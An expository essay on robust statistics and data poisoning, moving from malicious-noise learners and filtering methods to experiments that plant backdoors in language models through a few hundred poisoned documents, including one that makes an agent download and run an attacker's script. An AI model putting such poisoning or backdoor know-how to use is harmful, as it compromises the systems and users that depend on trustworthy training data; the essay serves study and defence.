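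Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, used the fact that false examples do the most damage when they pull in roughly the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction. Their learner finds the direction of greatest variance. As long as that variance is suspiciously large, it removes the examples that lie far out along that direction and searches again. It then averages the remaining examples. From m examples, each round removes at least 4m(ln m)/d false ones and at most 6d ln m genuine ones. The proof uses a sample of at least about d³ examples, so nearly all the removed examples are false.

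They also covered isotropic log-concave distributions. A distribution is isotropic if it has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave. Normal distributions can satisfy both conditions, as can uniform distributions over many convex shapes.

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, removed the dependence on dimension for these distributions. Their learner starts with a rough halfspace and uses only the examples in a band around its boundary, since the halfspaces still under consideration classify nearly all examples outside the band the same way. It reduces the weight of outliers in the band and minimises a version of the penalty used in support vector machines. This gives a halfspace with a smaller error, and the learner repeats the process with a narrower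 band.

In the last round, the band contains a share of order ε of the genuine examples, so a moderately accurate rule inside it is enough. If η is a small enough fraction of ε, the false examples are a minority in the band even if the attacker puts all of them there. Minimising the penalty over all the data at once would tolerate an η of only about ε²/√d, because the attacker could place every false example directly opposite the true direction.

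The table uses ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000. The papers don't give usable constants, so the last column sets each one to 1 and ignores any logarithms omitted from the column before it.

| Method | Genuine examples | Order of the malicious rate tolerated | Formula's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean batches | Any distribution | ε/d | 0.001% |
| Averaging | Uniform in a ball | ε/√d | 0.1% |
| Averaging without close pairs | Uniform in a ball | ε/d^(1/4) | 1% |
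| Klivans and colleagues | Uniform in a ball | ε²/log(d/ε) | 0.09% |
| Klivans and colleagues | Isotropic log-concave | ε³/log²(d/ε) | 0.0008% |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Isotropic log-concave | ε | 10% |

The last value is above the theoretical limit of 9.1 per cent, so the true constant must be below 1 and may be far below it. The figures for Klivans and colleagues show that a better dependence on dimension doesn't guarantee a higher rate in practice, since in their formula it comes with an extra factor of ε.

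Awasthi and colleagues came within a constant factor of the limit by giving up the generality Kearns and Li wanted to keep. Their learner needs genuine examples to follow a particular kind of distribution and to have labels that all fit a halfspace through the origin. The cryptographic construction of 2025 showed that when a learner depends on the distribution, its tolerance of malicious noise may not carry over to an insider who chooses which records to corrupt.

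### A mean in ten thousand dimensions

The laboratory faces a similar problem even without labels. Suppose each reading consists of d numbers, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1, and an attacker controls a tenth of the readings. When d = 1, the attacker can bias the median by at most about 0.14. If the laboratory takes the median of each of the d numbers separately, the attacker can shift all d medians by that amount at once. The total error is then 0.14√d, or 14 standard deviations when d = 10,000.

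Discarding distant readings doesn't solve this. The noise in 10,000 coordinates puts a typical genuine reading about 100 standard deviations from the true centre. The attacker can place all the false readings at that distance in one direction, shifting the mean by 10 standard deviations without making any of them look more extreme than a genuine reading. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), the main difficulty is that nobody can recognise the outliers one at a time, even when together they move the mean a long way.

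The median works well along any single line, and Tukey proposed a point that is as central as possible along every line at once. For normal data, the error of this Tukey median is of order η in any number of dimensions, which is the best any method can do. But finding it is NP-hard in general, and the known exact methods take time exponential in d. In 1997 Huber complained that practical robust regression ought to handle a table of about 2,000 rows and 50 columns, a requirement that seemed to rule out all the recently proposed techniques.

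In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*) and Lai, Rao and Vempala (*Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*) independently found fast methods. Both groups relied on the fact that false readings can't shift the mean far without increasing the variance.

Let the mean of the false readings lie a distance D from the mean of the genuine ones. The overall mean then shifts by Δ = ηD. Along the line between the two means, the variance of all the readings is

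(1 − η)V₁ + ηV₂ + η(1 − η)D²,

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the genuine and false readings around their own means. Since D = Δ/η, the last term equals (1 − η)Δ²/η, or about Δ²/η when η is small. The attacker can't cancel it, because V₂ is never negative. In the laboratory, a shift of 10 adds 900 to a variance that would otherwise be about 1.

An attacker who spreads the false readings over many directions to hide them also shifts the mean less. Suppose he divides them equally among k perpendicular directions, still at distance 100. The mean then shifts by 10/√k, and the variance in each of these directions rises by about 1,000/k. With ten directions, the shift is 3.2 and the extra variance is about 100. To reduce the extra variance to 0.3, he needs about 3,300 directions, which reduces the shift to 0.17.

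An attacker who can also delete genuine readings can shift the mean without adding any distant points. Deleting the highest tenth along one line shifts the mean of the rest by about 0.2. The clean data therefore have to be stable, meaning that removing a small share of them barely changes the mean or the variance in any direction. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) says that many robust algorithms start from the fact that slightly modifying stable data can't move the mean far unless it changes the covariance significantly.

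### The filter

The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues turns this fact into a procedure:

1. Compute the mean of the readings and their covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance.
3. If that variance is close enough to what clean data would show, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each reading lies from the mean along that direction.
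5. Find a distance beyond which there are many more readings than clean data would produce, discard those readings, and start again.

Standard matrix routines find the direction of greatest variance quickly, so the second step doesn't require a search through every direction. The fifth step removes mainly false readings. Genuine readings become rare quickly away from the centre, so they can't account for a large excess of variance, and false readings must outnumber them somewhere in the tail. Some false readings may remain when the filter stops, but they can't be moving the mean very far, or the variance would still be too high.

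The stopping rule determines the error. For data with variance 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than normal ones, the filter accepts extra variance of order η log(1/η). Setting Δ²/η equal to this gives a shift of order

η√log(1/η),

with no dependence on d. At η = 0.10 the formula gives about 0.15 if the constant is 1, compared with 14 for the separate medians. The laboratory needs on the order of d/η² readings, apart from logarithms, or about a million.

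These guarantees require the laboratory to know the covariance of the clean readings. If it doesn't, it can also estimate the covariance robustly, but this takes on the order of d²/η² readings, about ten billion here. If it knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, a version of the filter still achieves an error of order σ√η. For each of these two broad classes of data, no method can improve on the filter's error by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited time.

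Lai and colleagues remove the most distant readings and then divide the space instead of filtering repeatedly. After the first step, the false readings can add only a limited total variance, so they can't add much in every direction. The ordinary mean must be nearly right in the half of the directions with the least variance. The method keeps the mean for those directions and repeats the process in the other half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. With 10,000 dimensions this takes about 14 rounds. Each round adds an error of order η at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras the total error is of order η√log d.

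For exactly normal data, the Tukey median's error, of order η, is still slightly smaller than the filter's. The formulas differ by a factor of √ln(1/η), which is about 1.5 at η = 0.10 and 2.1 at η = 0.01. Work in 2017 on statistical query algorithms, which use the data only to estimate averages, gave evidence that no efficient method can close this gap. Limited computing time therefore seems to increase the defender's error only slightly when estimating a mean, whereas for lists of conditions the known fast methods fall far short of the limit.

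### Trying the filter out

Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, report that a straightforward implementation of the first version of the filter often removed no outliers in realistic settings. So they measured distances from the median instead of the mean and adjusted the cut-off until the filter discarded roughly a fraction η of the data.

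They tested the method with these changes on normally distributed data in 100 to 400 dimensions, with η = 0.10 and 1,000 readings per dimension. Its error nearly matched that of the mean of the genuine readings alone, while the errors of the ordinary mean, simple pruning and the geometric median grew with the dimension. The experiments ran on a laptop. But the researchers designed the false readings and tuned the cut-offs by trial, so the experiments show that the method can work without testing its worst-case guarantee.

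The team also applied a version of the filter to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study had found that plotting these data along their two main directions of variation produces something like a map of Europe. A small number of false points ruined the map, and the filter mostly restored it. But the filter also discarded some genuine data, particularly from people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, and the researchers thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers, though a defender who cares about small groups might disagree. The filter's guarantee covers the mean of the whole population, and the filter can meet it while discarding a small share of genuine data, which may include nearly everyone in a small group.

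### When most of the data are false

All these methods need a majority of genuine data, for the same reason that no breakdown point can exceed one half. If only a tenth of the readings are genuine, the attacker can fabricate readings from nine other laboratories, each with its own centre and equally convincing noise.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied two ways round this. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns several answers and only one has to be accurate. If a share α of the data is genuine, the list should grow only polynomially with 1/α. In the example, the laboratory needs at least ten answers, since any of the ten centres could be the true one. In the semi-verified model, the learner also has a small set of examples known to be genuine. Charikar and colleagues obtained positive results in both settings, including for estimating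 the mean of a distribution with bounded variance.

A few trusted readings can be enough to choose from a list of precise candidates computed from the untrusted data, even when they are far too few to learn from directly. Suppose the list has ten candidate centres, at least five standard deviations apart, and one of them is exactly right. A single trusted reading is closest to the right one at least 94 per cent of the time, and the average of three almost always is. In 10,000 dimensions, estimating the centre to within one standard deviation from trusted readings alone would take about 10,000 of them.

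This could matter for spam filters and other systems that anyone can send data to, where false examples may outnumber genuine ones. The owner has to be sure that the trusted examples are genuine and represent the cases the system will handle. An attacker who gets examples into the trusted set can influence the choice directly.

### Deep networks

Neither these guarantees nor Steinhardt and colleagues' certificates cover the training of a deep neural network. The results on halfspaces assume a simple true rule and a well-behaved distribution, assumptions that photographs and written text don't meet.

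A learner could filter the gradients of individual examples before averaging them at each training step, but this would take very many examples and a very large matrix. Each gradient shows how an example would change the network's parameters, and has one coordinate per parameter. For a fairly small network with d = 1 million parameters and η = 0.01, the bounded-variance version of the filter would need on the order of d/η examples, or 100 million, for one average. The full covariance matrix would have a trillion entries. Even an accurate average gradient at every step wouldn't guarantee a good final model, because the loss isn't convex.

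The filter could instead work on the few hundred numbers that a trained network computes for each image just before it assigns a label. That makes the dimension manageable. But the network was trained on the poisoned data, so the attacker may have influenced those numbers, and the genuine images are not guaranteed to satisfy the filter's assumptions.

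## What the attack aims at and how its size is counted

The guarantees for means and halfspaces limit a learner's overall error, and they count false examples as a share of the training set. Neither measure may matter to a smuggling ring that wants to get one courier past a customs officer and can slip a fixed number of false records into the officer's file, however large the file is.

Even when the officer's overall error is low, the ring can sometimes make the officer misjudge any traveller it chooses. Suppose there are a hundred equally common kinds of traveller, and the ring can falsify enough records to make the officer wrong about any one kind, but never about two at once. The officer's overall error is then at most 1 per cent, but the ring can choose its courier first and then falsify the records that concern him, so that the officer misjudges him.

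An indiscriminate attacker corrupts the data once, before he knows the traveller, and the error is an average over all travellers. A targeted attacker knows the traveller first, so he can corrupt the data differently for each one. The targeted error is the probability that a random traveller is someone the attacker could make the learner misjudge, which is 100 per cent in this example.

### Attacks without a false label

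Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, studied a targeted attacker who can plant only correctly labeled records. As in malicious noise, he can replace each record with probability η (they write p). Because the labels are correct, he can claim that every planted record is genuine.

The attacker can still make the officer less likely to see the examples he needs. Suppose the officer trains on 55 travellers, one traveller in 55 is of the courier's kind, and the officer judges that kind correctly only if he has seen an example of it. Without an attack, there is a 36 per cent chance that he sees none. If the attacker controls a tenth of the places in the training set and fills them with other travellers, the chance rises to 40 per cent.

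The general attack works on any learner. Before filling a place, the attacker estimates by simulation how often the finished rule would misjudge his target, given the records so far. He then picks a replacement that makes a mistake more likely. If the learner misjudges the target with probability μ when nobody interferes, the attack raises this to almost

μ/(1 − η(1 − μ))

or more. For the officer the formula gives 39 per cent. The gain is modest, and there is none if μ is zero.

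The same attacker can't stop the officer from learning a good rule overall. All labels are correct, so the true rule still fits every record, and genuine records still contradict a bad rule, only a little less often. With η = 0.10, the officer needs 61 travellers instead of 55. But if the attacker can see the records before choosing which to replace, he can remove the few that contradict a bad rule, such as the two smugglers among 55 travellers. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that learning can then fail even though every label is correct.

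### A few hundred records in ten thousand

An attacker who sees the whole training set can do far more to a single target. Coin tosses illustrate the reason. In 10,000 fair tosses, there is only about a 1 per cent chance of getting 5,117 or more heads. But the number of heads is hardly ever below 4,884, so someone who can turn coins over almost never needs to turn more than 233 to reach 5,117.

Training sets behave similarly, as Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed. Consider all the honest training sets of m records that would make the learner misjudge the target, and let μ be the probability of drawing one of them. Unless μ is extremely small, nearly every other training set differs from one of these in only about √m records. A standard inequality puts the number of changes at no more than

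√(m/2) · (√ln(1/μ) + √ln(1/γ)),

except with probability γ. If μ and γ are both 0.01, about 300 changes are enough for 10,000 records, and about 3,000 for a million. The share falls from 3 per cent to 0.3. Every label stays correct, because the attacker only swaps one possible honest training set for another.

The result proves that suitable replacements exist, but an attacker may not be able to find them in a reasonable time. It also assumes that the learner's chance of failing on the target is not too small before the attack. A defender can take a vote to make that chance fall exponentially as the data grow, and the formula then gives a fixed share of the training set instead of √m changes.

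### Putting the verdict to a vote

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, split the training set into groups, train a separate rule on each, and take the majority vote. They adapted the idea from Levine and Feizi. They use about √(bm) groups if the attacker can replace b of the m records.

If the learner splits a million records, 100 of them false, into 10,000 groups of 100 and each group gets one vote, the attacker can spoil at most 100 groups, or 1 per cent of the votes. He can choose which groups to spoil with his target in mind, but this helps only if the other votes are nearly tied. If the attacker can also shuffle the file, the learner assigns records to groups by their content instead of their position.

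The vote also provides a certificate. If 7,000 of the 10,000 rules classify a traveller as a smuggler, an attacker must change at least 2,000 records to overturn the verdict.

Gao and colleagues prove that this defence can make the targeted error as small as the learner likes, given enough records. The result holds for every class that can be learned from clean data, as long as b grows more slowly than m. Against an attacker who can't predict the learner's random choices, one small random sample is enough, although this simpler method gives no certificate. If the learner draws 100 of the million records, the chance that they include any of the 100 false ones is at most 1 per cent.

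### When the share stays fixed

The result is different if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues' example has two horizontal circles, one above the other. Points on the upper circle are labeled positive and points on the lower one negative. The learner has to separate them with a plane through the midpoint between the circles, and the horizontal plane is correct.

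Suppose the attacker wants the learner to misjudge a point at three o'clock on the upper circle. He flips every label in a short arc around it and in the opposite arc, around nine o'clock on the lower circle. The level plane no longer fits all the labels, but a plane tilted by about 45 degrees does. If each arc covers 3.6 degrees, he has changed 1 per cent of the data. The tilted plane misjudges only 1 per cent of points, but he could have chosen any point as his target, so the targeted error is close to 100 per cent.

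More data would not help a learner that aims for perfect accuracy on clean data. The corrupted labels look exactly like the clean labels the learner would see if the tilted plane were correct, in which case it would have to choose that plane.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, found the best targeted error that a learner can guarantee at a fixed rate η. It is of order

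dη,

where d is the VC dimension, the measure of how varied the rules are. For planes through a fixed point in three dimensions, d is 3. At η = 0.01 the formula gives something like 3 per cent, apart from a constant, which seems to contradict the two circles.

The two results are consistent because Gao and colleagues' attack needs a learner whose error on clean data is well below η. Such a learner fits details as small as the arcs, but a learner that knows η can ignore them. For instance, it can learn a separate rule from each group of only 1/(10η) records and let the rules vote, so that false records reach at most a tenth of the groups. A rule learned from so few clean records has an error of order dη, up to a logarithmic factor, and the vote does about as well. However, the learner misses genuine patterns that are too rare to show up in such small groups.

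The factor d appears because a targeted attacker can use his whole budget in any of d places. Suppose 50 unrelated kinds of unusual traveller each make up 1 per cent of the population, and ordinary travellers make up the rest. With η = 0.01, the attacker can relabel all the records of one unusual kind. An officer who believes his file is then wrong about 1 per cent of travellers, but the attacker could have chosen any of the 50 kinds, so the targeted error is 50 per cent. For indiscriminate attacks, the corresponding limit of 2η does not depend on d.

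These results assume that some rule is perfectly correct. If even the best rule makes mistakes, Hanneke and colleagues' learner has error at most a constant multiple of that rule's error, plus a term of order dη. They also show that a targeted attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least twice as many mistakes as the best rule, in some cases with only two candidate rules.

### Certifying a single verdict

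A certificate based on votes shows that an attacker couldn't have changed a prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. For example, poisoning can't change the predictions of a classifier that gives every input the same label, even though many of them may be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* gives a stronger certificate, which guarantees that a particular prediction is correct as long as the attacker changed no more than a stated share of the data.

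Suppose the officer has 1,000 records, and every rule that would clear a certain traveller disagrees with at least 62 of those records. The true rule disagrees only with false records, so if the attacker falsified at most 61, it disagrees with at most 61. It therefore can't clear this traveller, and he must be a smuggler. The officer can certify this verdict up to η = 0.061, even if the attacker knew in advance which traveller the officer would meet.

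To find the 62, the officer adds many copies of the traveller to the file, all labelled "innocent", and looks for the rule with the fewest disagreements. The copies ensure that this rule clears him, and the officer then counts its disagreements with the original records. The search can be slow in general, but the paper builds on Awasthi and colleagues' learner to give a fast method for halfspaces when the genuine examples follow a log-concave distribution.

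The learner can certify its label for a point only if all the rules with few enough disagreements with the training data give that point the same label. The paper proves that no learner can do better. On the two circles, the learner can certify almost no points, because for every point there is a plane that misclassifies it and hardly any others. A learner that votes may label most of the points correctly, but it can't prove that its label for any particular point is correct.

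The guarantee also fails if the true rule is not among the candidates, which is hard to rule out for photographs or text. An attacker who stays within the stated share can't produce a wrong verdict with a valid certificate, but he may be able to stop the officer from certifying anything useful.

### What an outsider could buy

Most of these theorems measure the attack as a share of the data. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated how large a share an outsider could obtain in practice. One of their examples was LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. It is distributed as a list of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired address can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, gives their estimate as 0.01 per cent of the collection, or some 40,000 images, for about $60.

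Carlini and colleagues also argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) estimated that this much text would make up about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common training set for language models.

If attacks needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, attackers would have to supply more poison as training sets grew, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison. Earlier experiments on language models assumed that the attacker controls 0.1 per cent of the text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that is 260 million tokens of poison.

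### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly and colleagues tested this assumption. They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended with several hundred random tokens. They aimed to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

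The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not succeed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. This can't be the whole explanation, because quadrupling the clean text made little difference even when the model stayed the same size. The researchers trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well.

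They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Whether the training set held 1,000 or 100,000 examples, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned ones to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger more than 80 per cent of the time. But the number depends on how the owner trains the model. It ranged from 20 to 90 when they varied the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model.

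Souly and colleagues planted only simple behaviours, and they caution that more complex ones might need more data. They also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In their small test of this, further training on 2,000 well-chosen examples brought the success rate of the language-switching backdoor close to zero.

### Later tests

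*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the objection that making a model produce gibberish with 250 documents does not prove that 250 could teach a frontier model to steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which a trigger in the input was meant to make the model issue a command to download and run the attacker's script. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens, then trained each model on clean data to operate a computer. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

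| Model size | Ordinary trigger (file paths containing a company's name) | Rare trigger (a string of unusual punctuation marks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

So a complex backdoor can survive clean training, at least in models of this size. The largest model still ran the command occasionally when the poisoned share was 0.0005 per cent. That share came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But all three models read the same amount of text, so the table can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of their share.

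Larger models are not always more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used planted comments in public discussions to make models favour one of two answers. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001 per cent of the text raised that answer's score from 55.3 per cent to 58.3. Poisoning 0.1 per cent raised it to 73.9. After clean instruction tuning, about 40 per cent of the effect remained in this model, compared with less than 15 per cent in the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

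*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) most directly challenges the idea of a constant number. It fine-tuned models to answer somebody called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 per cent however much clean data the researchers added, up to 400,000 examples. With only 500, adding clean data weakened the attack once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. (A batch is the set of examples behind one update of the model.)

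Clean data can also help the attacker. In the same paper, 3,000 poisoned examples in a set of 30,000 gave an average of 42.7 per cent with one model, while 2,500 in a set of 100,000 gave 92 per cent, though in a single run. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples alone predicts these results. Souly and colleagues' constant therefore seems to hold over a wide range of conditions, but not all.

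### Does a constant number contradict the theory?

Kearns and Li's theorem limits the overall error that an opponent can force. At a contamination rate of 0.00016 per cent, the limit is fewer than two mistakes in a million. Souly and colleagues' backdoor stays well within this limit, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text and the model behaves normally without it. The attacker does damage by supplying the trigger himself, and the theorem doesn't count errors on those inputs. The comparison is loose, though, because text prediction has no single perfectly correct rule.

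The poisoned share still matters for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how a model's overall quality on clean text declines as that share rises, and distinguishes this from the question Souly and colleagues asked.

The targeted results are a closer match, and they don't contradict Souly and colleagues' experiment either, although they seem to. Gao and colleagues proved that a learner that predicts by vote defeats any fixed number of false records once there is enough data, while in the experiment 250 documents kept working as the data grew. But the theorem applies to that special learner and to test cases from the same source as the clean data. Souly and colleagues trained ordinary language models and tested them on prompts that contained the trigger.

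### The share near the trigger

The number of poisoned documents may stay constant because the share that matters is the one near the trigger. If no clean document contains the trigger, the poisoned documents are the only evidence about what should follow it, however many clean documents on other subjects are added. The attacker on the two circles had the same advantage because he controlled every label around his target, though only 1 per cent of all the labels.

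The table gives the attacker's share of the documents that contain the trigger, if he plants 250.

| Clean documents | Trigger never occurs in them | Trigger occurs in one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100% | 96% |
| 100 million | 100% | 71% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 20% |

If this explanation is right, a constant number of poisoned documents is enough only for triggers that do not appear in clean text. For a phrase that people already use, the attacker would need more poisoned documents as the training set grew.

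This interpretation, which nobody has yet confirmed, extends Gao and colleagues' construction to language models. They did not make that extension themselves, Souly and colleagues don't propose it, and none of the later experiments tests it.

But some of Souly and colleagues' results fit it. In one fine-tuning experiment, they taught a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They increased the clean data a hundredfold, but only by adding harmless requests. The clean examples most like the poisoned ones were harmful requests with refusals, and there were always as many of these as there were poisoned examples. The experiment therefore diluted the poison in the whole training set but not in the part closest to the trigger. When they later trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, 50 to 100 examples weakened the backdoor considerably.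 Tens of thousands of irrelevant examples had not had this effect, although the relevant ones may have been more effective partly because they came last in training.

Other results fit the explanation less well. It doesn't account for the weaker attack in *Homeopathic Learning* when clean data spread 500 poisoned examples too thinly, unless some of the clean data also concerned Michael. A model may partly forget a pattern between examples. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the rare trigger did much worse than the ordinary one. Its position in the prompt doesn't account for the gap, because moving it from its usual place, in a block of text attached to the request, to a random position made little difference (12.5 per cent against 10.5 for the largest model). Still, the gap is only weak evidence against the explanation, because file paths that contain the company's name are probably uncommon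 in web text too.

An experiment could settle the matter by training models on increasing amounts of text, always with the same 250 poisoned documents, and adding some genuine documents in which ordinary text follows the trigger. The number of these genuine documents would stay fixed in one series of models and grow in proportion to the training set in the other. If the backdoor depends on the poisoned share of the documents containing the trigger, it should survive in the first series and fade in the second. If it depends only on the number of poisoned documents, it should survive in both, and if it depends on their share of the whole training set, it should fade in both.
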